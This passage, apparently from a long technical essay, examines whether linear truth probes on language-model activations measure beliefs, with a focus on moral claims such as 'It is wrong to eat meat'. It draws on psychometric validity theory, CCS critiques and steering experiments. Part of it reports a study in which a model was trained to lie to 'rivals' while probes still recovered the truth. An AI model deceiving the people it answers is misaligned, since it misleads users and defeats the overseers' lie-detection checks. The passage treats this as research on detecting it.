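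- **Operationalism** says that the latent variable is nothing more than a calculation from the scores.
- **Constructivism** says that it is a product of the human mind and needn't exist independently of measurement. (This is a different view from constructivism about morality.)
- **Realism** says that it exists whether or not anyone measures it.

Borsboom and colleagues reject operationalism because it implies that every test measures its own attribute. A test made of questions a and b could then never measure the same intelligence as a test made of questions b and c. Likewise, if "what the model takes to be true" meant only "what this probe returns", a probe fitted on cities and a probe fitted on Spanish words would measure different things by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether they agree about the meat claim.

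Their main argument for realism is that testers think they can be wrong. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, psychologists accept that Jane may still be more intelligent, and can even estimate how likely such a mistake is. But there can only be a mistake if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. They quote Messick's summary: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist."

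Anyone who says the probe got the model's view of eating meat wrong must assume that the model has such a view independently of the probe.

However, the argument shows only that people who talk about measurement error assume realism. Neither the argument nor a good statistical fit shows that the attribute exists. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the experimenter treated the results as answers to test questions. The data fitted a standard model of ability perfectly, though the results didn't depend on any ability. They also point out that the data used to support five continuous personality traits would support six distinct personality types equally well. So even a probe that cleanly separates true statements from false ones doesn't show whether the model has degrees of confidence or just a few categories, such as "true", "false" and "no idea".

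### Causes and composites

Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish attributes that cause their indicators (the observations used to measure them) from attributes composed of them. Dominance is usually treated as a cause. Dominant people tend to agree with "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others" because they are dominant. In the simplest version, a person's answer to question i is

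yᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

where θ is the person's dominance, λᵢ is how strongly dominance affects that answer, and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. Psychologists call this a reflective model. It implies that the answers correlate only because of θ, so among people who are equally dominant, the answers should be unrelated.

Socioeconomic status is different. A researcher might calculate it from income, education and neighborhood:

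η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + γ₃y₃ + ζ

Here η is the person's status, each γ is the weight given to one ingredient, and ζ is whatever the ingredients leave out. This is a formative model, in which a raise improves someone's status but isn't caused by that improvement. The composite may help predict health, for example, even if it doesn't exist as a separate thing.

A probe's formula, w·x + b, doesn't show which kind of attribute the probe measures. It is a weighted sum, like the formative equation, but psychologists also use weighted sums of answers to estimate attributes such as extraversion, which they treat as causes of those answers.

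Suppose the sentence got 1.0 of the 1.5 total behind our 0.82 score because people often assert it, and the other 0.5 because it is short and plain. These features are unrelated, so no single state of the model would correspond to the total, and a longer version of the sentence would lose the 0.5. But if the model's acceptance of the claim causes the score, different wordings of the claim should all score high, and their scores should rise or fall together when that acceptance changes.

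The distinction also matters when a researcher averages a model's scores over many moral claims, such as those about eating meat, abortion and the death penalty, and calls the result its "moral strictness". The average might be a convenient summary, but the researcher would need further evidence to show that the model has a general strictness that causes the individual scores.

### From differences between people to one model

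Even if a latent variable is real, it may not exist inside any individual. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. He tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A description of this process would mention perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence as a step. Psychologists introduced general intelligence to explain why some people score higher than others, and it may do that well without being a mechanism in Einstein's head.

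Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had a different internal structure, with one attribute driving one person's answers, two driving another's, and so on. A simple model with one or two attributes fitted the population very well, even when it was wrong about most of the people in it.

Height, by contrast, varies between people along the same dimension on which a single person can change. Einstein in platform shoes, for example, can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues think that this may also be true of some psychological attributes, such as mood, but that researchers have to show it in each case.

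A truth probe usually compares statements within one model, so the statements are like the people in an intelligence study. The probe's direction is the one that best separates true statements from false ones across the whole set. This doesn't imply that the model uses a single state of acceptance when it processes each statement. The model might recall where cities are but calculate which number is larger, and a probe fitted on both kinds of statement could still separate true from false. The 0.82 would then show where the meat claim falls relative to the other statements, but concluding that the model accepts the claim would require a further argument.

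For people, Borsboom and colleagues advise studying the individual over time. This is difficult because people remember their earlier answers, so psychologists would, in theory, need to erase that memory before asking the same question again. With a language model this is easy, since each new conversation starts from the same state. Running the same sentence again would give essentially the same activation, so the researcher has to change something, for instance by putting an argument or a new fact before the sentence. The researcher can then check whether the score for that one sentence moves as a belief should.

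Weinberger objects that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions of latent variable models must be. If Weinberger is right, a probe's accuracy in sorting statements isn't enough to show that its score measures belief, and experiments on single statements are essential.

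### Four standards for a belief in a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to be called one. The four standards loosely match the kinds of evidence in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018) describes as among the most authoritative sources on measurement. The 2014 edition lists evidence from a test's content, the processes by which people respond, the test's internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

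| Standard | What it requires | Closest kind of validity evidence | Without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct scores on claims the model should know | Relation to an outside criterion | Fails for contested claims |
| Coherence | Consistent scores for reworded and logically related claims | Internal structure | Mostly survives |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the score in every subject area | Whether a relation to a criterion generalizes | The usual test fails |
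| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Response processes, and experiments on behavior | Survives if we know what the belief should lead to |

**Accuracy** applies only where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. They exclude claims such as "humans have free will", and the same reason rules out contested moral claims. They also considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, which could in principle apply to moral claims. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, and because true beliefs better explain why a model performs well.

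Accuracy isn't sufficient even for facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the data for probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

**Coherence** requires the scores of logically related sentences to be consistent. "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" should get the same score, and a method that works for two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. We can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, a model that is confident that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should be equally confident that it isn't odd.

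We first have to decide which moral claims contradict each other. "Wrong" and "not wrong" do on most views, but an error theorist can consistently reject both "wrong" and "permissible". If some moral claims are neither true nor false, even a sentence and its negation might both deserve low scores.

Some tests of coherence also need an answer key indirectly, because they apply the laws of probability and a raw probe score isn't a probability. Researchers can calibrate the scores, so that about 80% of the statements scoring 0.8 are true, but this requires knowing which statements are true. For moral claims, they would have to use a calibration based on factual claims. Simpler checks don't need an answer key. Rewordings of a statement should score about the same, and "A and B" should never score higher than A alone.

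A probe could pass all of these checks and still measure public opinion. Suppose that of three people, one thinks it is wrong to eat meat and wrong to wear fur, one objects only to meat, and one objects only to fur. Two thirds accept each claim, one third accept both, and everyone accepts at least one. These shares obey the laws of probability (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), as they always will if each person is consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that would satisfy coherence, but a strict majority verdict might not, because in this example most people accept each claim and most reject the combination. So coherence could expose a probe that tracks the majority view, but not one that tracks the share of people who agree.

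**Uniformity** is the standard a probe must meet if it is fitted on claims about cities and then applied to moral claims. Researchers normally test it by checking the probe's accuracy in a new subject area, but they can't do this for contested moral claims, which have no agreed answers. Moral claims that nearly everyone accepts could provide a partial test, but a probe that tracks consensus would pass it too. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's work, where plain and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. They stress that uniformity depends on the available methods. If we knew in advance where a model represents each kind of claim, a more complicated way of reading its beliefs could still be uniform.

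**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model starts recommending the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. Here we can see that the advice got worse. For the meat claim, there is no agreed way to judge whether a menu got better or worse, but pushing the claim toward "true" should still lead the model to suggest menus with less meat.

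Even this prediction depends on an assumption about the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them, but lead to very different behavior in each case. A moral belief might also have little effect on a model with a stronger aim of giving users the recipes they ask for.

Use also differs from the causal account of validity. Steering, which means changing activations along a direction, tests whether the state that the probe reads affects the model's output. The causal account requires that the model's belief affect the probe's score. A state could influence menus because it represents what users will approve of, and the probe would then pass the test of use without measuring a moral belief.

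Herrmann and Levinstein compare their standards with three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for representations of grammar. Harding requires an activation pattern to carry information about a property, to be used by the model in its task, and to be capable of misrepresenting that property. The first criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, and the second is close to their use standard. They consider the third redundant, since anything that represents truth can mark a false claim as true. On a simple expressivist view, though, a moral attitude represents nothing and so can't misrepresent anything, so Harding's criteria would not apply to it.

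Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They fitted linear probes to whole activations and to the output of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on diverse data yielded truth directions that were consistent across subject areas, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays roughly the right role.

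This is good evidence that probes can find something belief-like. The evidence is weaker for moral claims, because the weakest result was for coherence, the standard easiest to test without known answers. The accuracy result depends on known answers, and directions that work consistently across several subject areas may not work for contested moral claims.

### Two kinds of realism

Realism about the latent variable here means that the model's acceptance of "It is wrong to eat meat" is a real state that causes the score. Someone can accept this without accepting moral realism, or the reverse. An error theorist can think that a model really believes eating meat is wrong, and a moral realist can think that the probe has found only a composite of wording and popularity. Realism about the latent variable can also be correct for one claim and not another, since a model might have a settled view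 about Paris and none about meat.

The table shows what a high score for the meat claim could mean in each case. Relativists and moral constructivists belong in the right-hand column, though they would add that the model's view can still be correct by some person's or group's standards.

| | There are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks | There are no such facts |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's acceptance is a real state that causes the score** | The score estimates a belief that may be right or wrong. The probe can misread the model, and the model can be mistaken about eating meat. | The score estimates a real state, and the probe can misread it. For an error theorist, the state is a false belief. For an expressivist, it is an attitude, if a truth probe can detect one. |
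| **There is no such state, and the score is only a summary of the activation** | There is a fact about whether eating meat is wrong, but the score doesn't report the model's opinion of it. It might happen to correlate with the moral facts, though we would have no agreed way to check. | The score reports neither a moral fact nor a moral opinion. It may still help predict what the model will write, and those predictions can be right or wrong. |

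## Why training on settled facts leaves the target undetermined

On settled facts, the true statements are nearly always the ones that most people accept and that a capable model will endorse. A probe fitted on such statements could be tracking truth, common acceptance or the model's endorsement, and its accuracy would look the same in each case.

### One set of labels, three targets

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on 1,000 statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Lima is in Norway". The true statements are also the ones most people accept and the ones the model will say yes to when someone asks if they are true, so labeling the statements by any of these three properties gives the same 1,000 labels. If the probe classifies 980 statements correctly, it scores 98% under all three labelings. Neither that score nor a test on more statements of the same kind can show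 which property the probe detects.

The researcher then scores "It is wrong to eat meat". Suppose the model assigns a high probability to the claim being true and even odds to most people accepting it, but usually avoids endorsing moral claims when asked. A probe that had learned to track the model's confidence in the claim would return 0.9, one that had learned to track the claim's estimated popularity would return 0.5, and one that had learned to predict the model's answer would return 0.2.

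The probe might also have learned a mixture of the three properties. If the model represents them along separate directions, any weighted average of them fits the training labels equally well. A mixture of 80% truth and 20% popularity gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, the score from the earlier sections. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, which would favor an equal mixture if the three properties were equally prominent, giving a score of about 0.53. The penalty selects a single probe, but it does so based on the size of the weights, which is unrelated to what the model believes.

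Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list other properties that would fit the usual training sets about as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by person X". They trace the problem to the labels. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and even "France is hexagonal". When a popular mistake is labelled true, a probe that tracks popular belief fits that label better than one that tracks truth. One of the standard datasets contains the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly true.

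### The negation test and its repair

Levinstein and Herrmann found, in the negation test mentioned earlier, that their probes had learned something other than truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for LLaMA 30b and trained them on topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on a separate set of scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing, on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding those scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53% to 60%.

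A probe that detected whether the words of a sentence belong together but ignored "not" would do well on the original facts and badly on their negations. If the training set has almost no negations, fitting a probe to it won't favor one that detects truth over this one.

This failure largely disappears in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted anything above chance as a success, which is a lenient standard, but the trend supports their view that the earlier failures came more from the models than from the probes.

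Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could have produced a truth direction that wasn't in the model. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. All four probes scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. The direction therefore comes from the model's training.

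Adding negated statements to the training data rules out only one alternative explanation of what the probe measures, though. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false and most people reject it, so it would still get the same label whether we labeled statements by truth or by popularity.

### Searching without labels

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search or CCS, might seem better suited to moral claims. As described earlier, it compares a "Yes" and a "No" version of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Researchers first standardize the activations of the two versions separately, to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. They then look for the probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, added up over all the questions:

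[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, pushes the two scores toward a sum of one, and the second, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller score toward zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero with any yes-or-no classification of the questions. For each question the classification marks "yes", such a probe returns 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. For the other questions, it returns 0 for the "Yes" text and 1 for the "No" text.

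- The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero whether h marks the questions whose correct answer is yes, the questions to which most Americans would answer yes, or the questions with an even number of letters.

The theorem allows the probe to be any function of the activations. Real CCS probes are weighted sums passed through a sigmoid, so they never reach exactly 0 or 1. They can only make classifications that a single direction can separate, and may well be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that low-loss probes exist for arbitrary classifications, not that CCS will find them. Still, the theorem means that a low loss is no evidence that CCS has found the model's knowledge. Which classification CCS finds depends on which features are prominent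 in the activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a simple case of this when they applied CCS to plain sentences and their negations. Their probes achieved a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes gave scores near 1 to the affirmative sentences and near 0 to the negated ones. Such scores keep the loss low because they are confident and add up to one, but they don't depend on which sentence is true.

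### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether CCS would find irrelevant features in practice. They gave film reviews to the model Chinchilla-70B to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They compared CCS with two simpler label-free methods, one that finds the direction in which activations vary most and one that sorts activations into two clusters. All three had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points.

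In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert with whom "everyone agrees" and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the experimenters had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

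In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, but she never stated an opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The simpler methods still gave the right answers.

CCS may detect the beliefs of whichever character the prompt describes, but Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for the stated-opinion result: the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the proposed answer. Either way, someone who used CCS on moral questions could end up measuring an opinion mentioned in the prompt.

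### The dispute over the banana result

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that the banana result was possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both the same score, and the two scores can't add up to one. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination, for example by returning a high score for "positive" followed by "Banana" and for "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low score otherwise. Farquhar's co-author Rohin Shah replied that models represent each such combination along its own direction, even when they have no obvious use for it.

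In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove Rohin's claim, which he thought was absurd. He put "Alice:" in front of half of a set of statements about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B classified the statements with near-perfect accuracy by whether they had either Alice as the speaker or a negation, but not both. Marks concluded that Rohin was right.

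Ordinary truth probes can have the same problem whenever a feature never varies during training. A purely factual training set contains no moral statements, so "true" has the same labels as "true if factual, false if moral", a combination that gives the opposite answer for every moral claim. If the model represented both equally prominently, the probe would learn an equal mixture of them, and Marks's argument implies that its accuracy would drop to chance on moral claims.

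Probes usually still work when a feature that was constant in training changes. Marks found that a probe fitted on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, and Shah suggested that simple features are more prominent than combinations of them. But such a change can also make a probe much less reliable. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation helped considerably.

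In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how many directions would pass for truth by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the previous ones. Even the twentieth probe was nearly as accurate as the first on most datasets. Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because the evaluation lets researchers reverse a probe that does worse than chance.

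A researcher who helped develop CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and that the 20 directions might be equivalent in practice if they sort statements into the same two groups. This is a fair defense for factual questions, but for moral claims, agreement on the factual statements is not enough, because the 20 probes could still score the meat claim differently.

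### Experiments that pull the targets apart

Two studies from 2026 created cases in which truth and a rival target had different labels. The first, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, July 2026), had four models answer math problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. The important cases are those in which the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one, and a probe for correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher.

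Lu trained probes on math and tested them on films, and vice versa, using only labels for whether the answers were correct. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for that reversed ranking between 0.567 and 0.874.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect errors, but it weakly supports the belief reading, which needs a probe that tracks the model's judgment rather than the correct answer. Lu points out that the model's judgment of an answer may reflect fluency or familiarity. The study also measured that judgment by the model's reply to a yes-or-no question, so it can't separate what the model accepts from what it will say. The cases come from questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and was confident in its judgments, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur.

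The second study, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026), used a simple game. The prompt states a secret, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and the person asking for it is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

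With allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A probe fitted only on these trials therefore gets identical labels for both, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one on those trials.

Jayabahu trained the model Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. A probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals. The same probe would have an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and a probe fitted on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. The 0.006 therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

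The training labels don't determine which target a probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret, probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on new ally trials for the same prompt but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, a difference that no test on allies alone would have revealed.

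The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the extra data may account for part of its improvement. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe could be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. When the model had to work out the secret by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe's accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, which is some evidence against simple copying. But in the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, steering along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth is recoverable from the activations, not that the model believes or uses it.

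### What control tasks can rule out

A probe might also score well because it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

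| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is nearly as accurate when trained on random labels. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence that the language model represents parts of speech. A similar control for a truth probe could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city.

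Other researchers have questioned how to interpret the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble natural language, because it gives a word such as "love" one fixed label even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. So accuracy on the task depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's ability to memorize.

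When several properties share the same labels, high selectivity can't show which of them the activations encode. In the example with 1,000 statements, "true", "accepted by most people" and "the model will answer yes" all have the same accuracy on the real task and the same accuracy on the control, so they have the same selectivity. In such cases, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

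A control can show more if researchers design it to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would reach the right answer from a given point in its reasoning. The probes might have learned only which positions succeed more often. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among examples at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control, so they had learned more than position. Someone could similarly shuffle truth labels among equally popular statements, but this works only if some equally popular statements differ in truth.

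### Include items on which the targets disagree

The remedy is to train and test on items whose labels differ between the rival targets. Suppose the researcher adds 250 popular misconceptions to the 1,000 statements. A probe that matches truth 98% of the time would still be 98% accurate. A probe that matches popularity 98% of the time would classify only 5 of the 250 misconceptions correctly, so its overall accuracy would fall to 79%.

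One type of item cannot distinguish all three targets, which are truth, popularity and the model's answer. Misconceptions that the model rejects separate truth from popularity, but not from the model's answer. That requires items where the model's answer is false, such as a question about a plain fact after an instruction to lie.

| Item | Is it true? | Do most people accept it? | Will the model answer yes? |
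|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Humans have exactly five senses" | No | Probably | Probably not |
| "The city of Paris is in France", after an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is wrong to eat meat" | No accepted label | A survey can provide a label | We can ask the model |

Moral items can therefore help distinguish popularity from the model's answers, and later tests use them to separate belief from consensus. But they can't provide a label for "true", because the sides don't agree on an answer key. If researchers chose the labels themselves, they would fit the probe to their own moral views. Claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as "It is wrong to torture children for fun", don't help either, because truth and popularity coincide again.

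If a probe is meant to measure what the model believes, it would be better to train it on labels for what the model itself accepts, but Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for labeling what a model knows. A researcher can still train a probe on factual claims for which the rival readings imply different labels, and then apply it to moral claims. This assumes that the model represents its acceptance of factual and moral claims in the same way.

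## Applying and intervening on probes with moral statements

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report evidence that models represent their acceptance of factual and moral claims in the same way. They found a direction in a model's activations that tracked its verdicts on moral and political statements as well as simple facts. If this direction represents acceptance, a probe fitted on statements about cities might also work on the claim about meat. But the direction could instead represent something less useful, such as a tendency to say yes.

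### One axis for values and facts

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format, the model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it rated the statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model was about to give a verdict rather than only processing the statement.

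They then used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most. The method needs no labels, but the researchers had chosen the 134 statements for this step so that the model supported about half of them, which made the main axis more likely to separate support from opposition. At layer 28, this axis accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated strongly with the model's choice (r = 0.892). No other axis had a correlation above 0.3. The two answer formats gave similar but not identical axes (r = 0.761).

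To test whether the model uses this axis, the researchers shifted its activations along the axis while it judged news headlines. Shifting them toward "support" made the model rate headlines as more positive, and shifting them toward "oppose" had the reverse effect. The same intervention changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on its choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana".

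They also looked for an axis for facts. The model answered "right" or "wrong" to 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and the researchers called the main axis of variation in this task the "Objective Truth Axis". The activations' positions along this axis correlated almost perfectly with their positions along the axis from the value statements (r = 0.995). The correlation was 0.988 when they used simple sums instead, and 0.964 when they used judgments of whether single words were positive or negative. They therefore named the axis from the value statements the valence-assent axis, where valence is how good something seems and assent is agreement that a claim is true.

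Steering changed the model's reasons as well as its answers. When the researchers pushed it toward accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was right. On a factual question about toads and frogs, it stressed either their differences or their shared classification, depending on the direction of the push. On debatable claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth," it argued for whichever side the researchers pushed it toward. Another model judging the arguments still rated 66.7% of them as sound at the strongest push toward opposition, compared with 36.7% at the strongest push toward support.

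The main results held in all eight models tested, which came from four families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each had such an axis in its middle layers, and steering along it shifted judgments of both value statements and headlines. In every model, steering against the truth also produced more reasoning that was coherent but false.

The steady effect on value statements is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers only used steering strengths within a range where average support rose steadily. That choice did not guarantee an effect on headlines or facts, so those results are better evidence that the axis is general.

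### What a correlation of 0.995 can hide

Positions along two axes can correlate almost perfectly even if the axes point in quite different directions. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. When the model is about to answer "right", its activations lie around (10, 0), and when about to answer "wrong", around (−10, 0). The second number varies by about 1 either way, for unrelated reasons. The truth axis is then (1, 0).

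On an axis about 50 degrees from the truth axis, (0.64, 0.77), the "right" activations score around 6.4 and the "wrong" ones around −6.4, while the second number typically adds or subtracts only 0.8. Positions along the two axes correlate at 0.99 because nearly all the variation comes from the gap between the two clusters. But if a new kind of statement, such as a moral claim, had the activation (0, 10), it could score 0 on the truth axis and 7.7 on the other.

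The real axes are about this far apart. Lu and colleagues report in their supplement that the axes correlate at only 0.640 in the 14-billion-parameter model, and at between 0.382 and 0.804 across all eight models. This is still a substantial overlap, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would correlate at close to zero. It supports the claim that judgments of value and fact share a component, but it doesn't show that one probe could replace the other.

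The "truth axis" may not track truth either. In seven of the eight models, the supplement's measurements predicted the model's own answers to the alphabet questions better than they predicted the correct answers. For Gemma-2-9B, which got only 51% of these questions right, the AUROC was 1.000 for its own answers and 0.706 for the correct ones. An axis that represented the model's beliefs, including its false ones, would produce this result, but so would a readiness to answer "right".

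Qwen2.5-72B is the exception. It answered 78% of the questions correctly, but the axis predicted the truth with an AUROC of 0.999 and the model's own answers with an AUROC of only 0.938. If the axis only measured the model's readiness to answer "right", it should predict the answers at least as well as the truth. So in the largest model, the axis may be closer to what the model has computed than to what it is about to output, though 100 questions about the alphabet are weak evidence.

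### Belief, approval or readiness to say yes

Accepting a claim, viewing something favorably and giving an affirmative answer coincide in nearly all of these tasks, so the axis could represent any of the three. For example, a model that supports legal abortion accepts the statement, approves of the policy and answers A.

Some simple versions of the "readiness to say yes" explanation fail. The axis doesn't reflect a preference for a particular token, because the affirmative answer was "A" in one task, "M" in another, "right" in a third and a high number in the rating tasks. It doesn't reflect a preference for the first option either, because the rating prompt mentioned opposition first.

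The reasoning experiments give mixed evidence on whether steering affects the model's reasoning or only its answer. The model wrote its reasons before its answer, and steering changed those reasons, so the axis affects more than the final choice. But steering against the truth also produced more cases in which the reasoning was correct and the final answer contradicted it, which looks like an effect on the answer alone.

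An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by using statements that are true but describe something bad, or false but describe something good, and asking about each one in two ways. The table shows where each statement should fall on the axis under each explanation.

| Statement | Belief | Approval | Readiness to say yes, after "Is this true?" | Readiness to say yes, after "Is this false?" |
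|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccination wiped out smallpox" | High | High | High | Low |
| "Smallpox killed millions of people" | High | Low | High | Low |
| "Nobody has ever died of smallpox" | Low | High | Low | High |
| "Smallpox still kills millions of people every year" | Low | Low | Low | High |

Steering would provide a second test. Suppose the researcher asks the model whether it is false that smallpox killed millions of people, and pushes its activations toward the "support" end of the axis. The model should become more likely to answer no if the axis represents belief that smallpox killed millions, and more likely to answer yes if it represents readiness to say yes.

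Moral claims allow a similar comparison. A model that accepts "It is wrong to eat meat" disapproves of eating meat, so the sentence should score high on the probe if the probe measures belief and low if it measures approval of the practice. Even a clear result would not settle what accepting the claim consists in, because an expressivist would say that it consists in disapproving of eating meat.

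### Truth, harmfulness and moral category

Other researchers have found directions that separate various kinds of moral statements, but a direction can separate statements without tracking whether the model accepts them.

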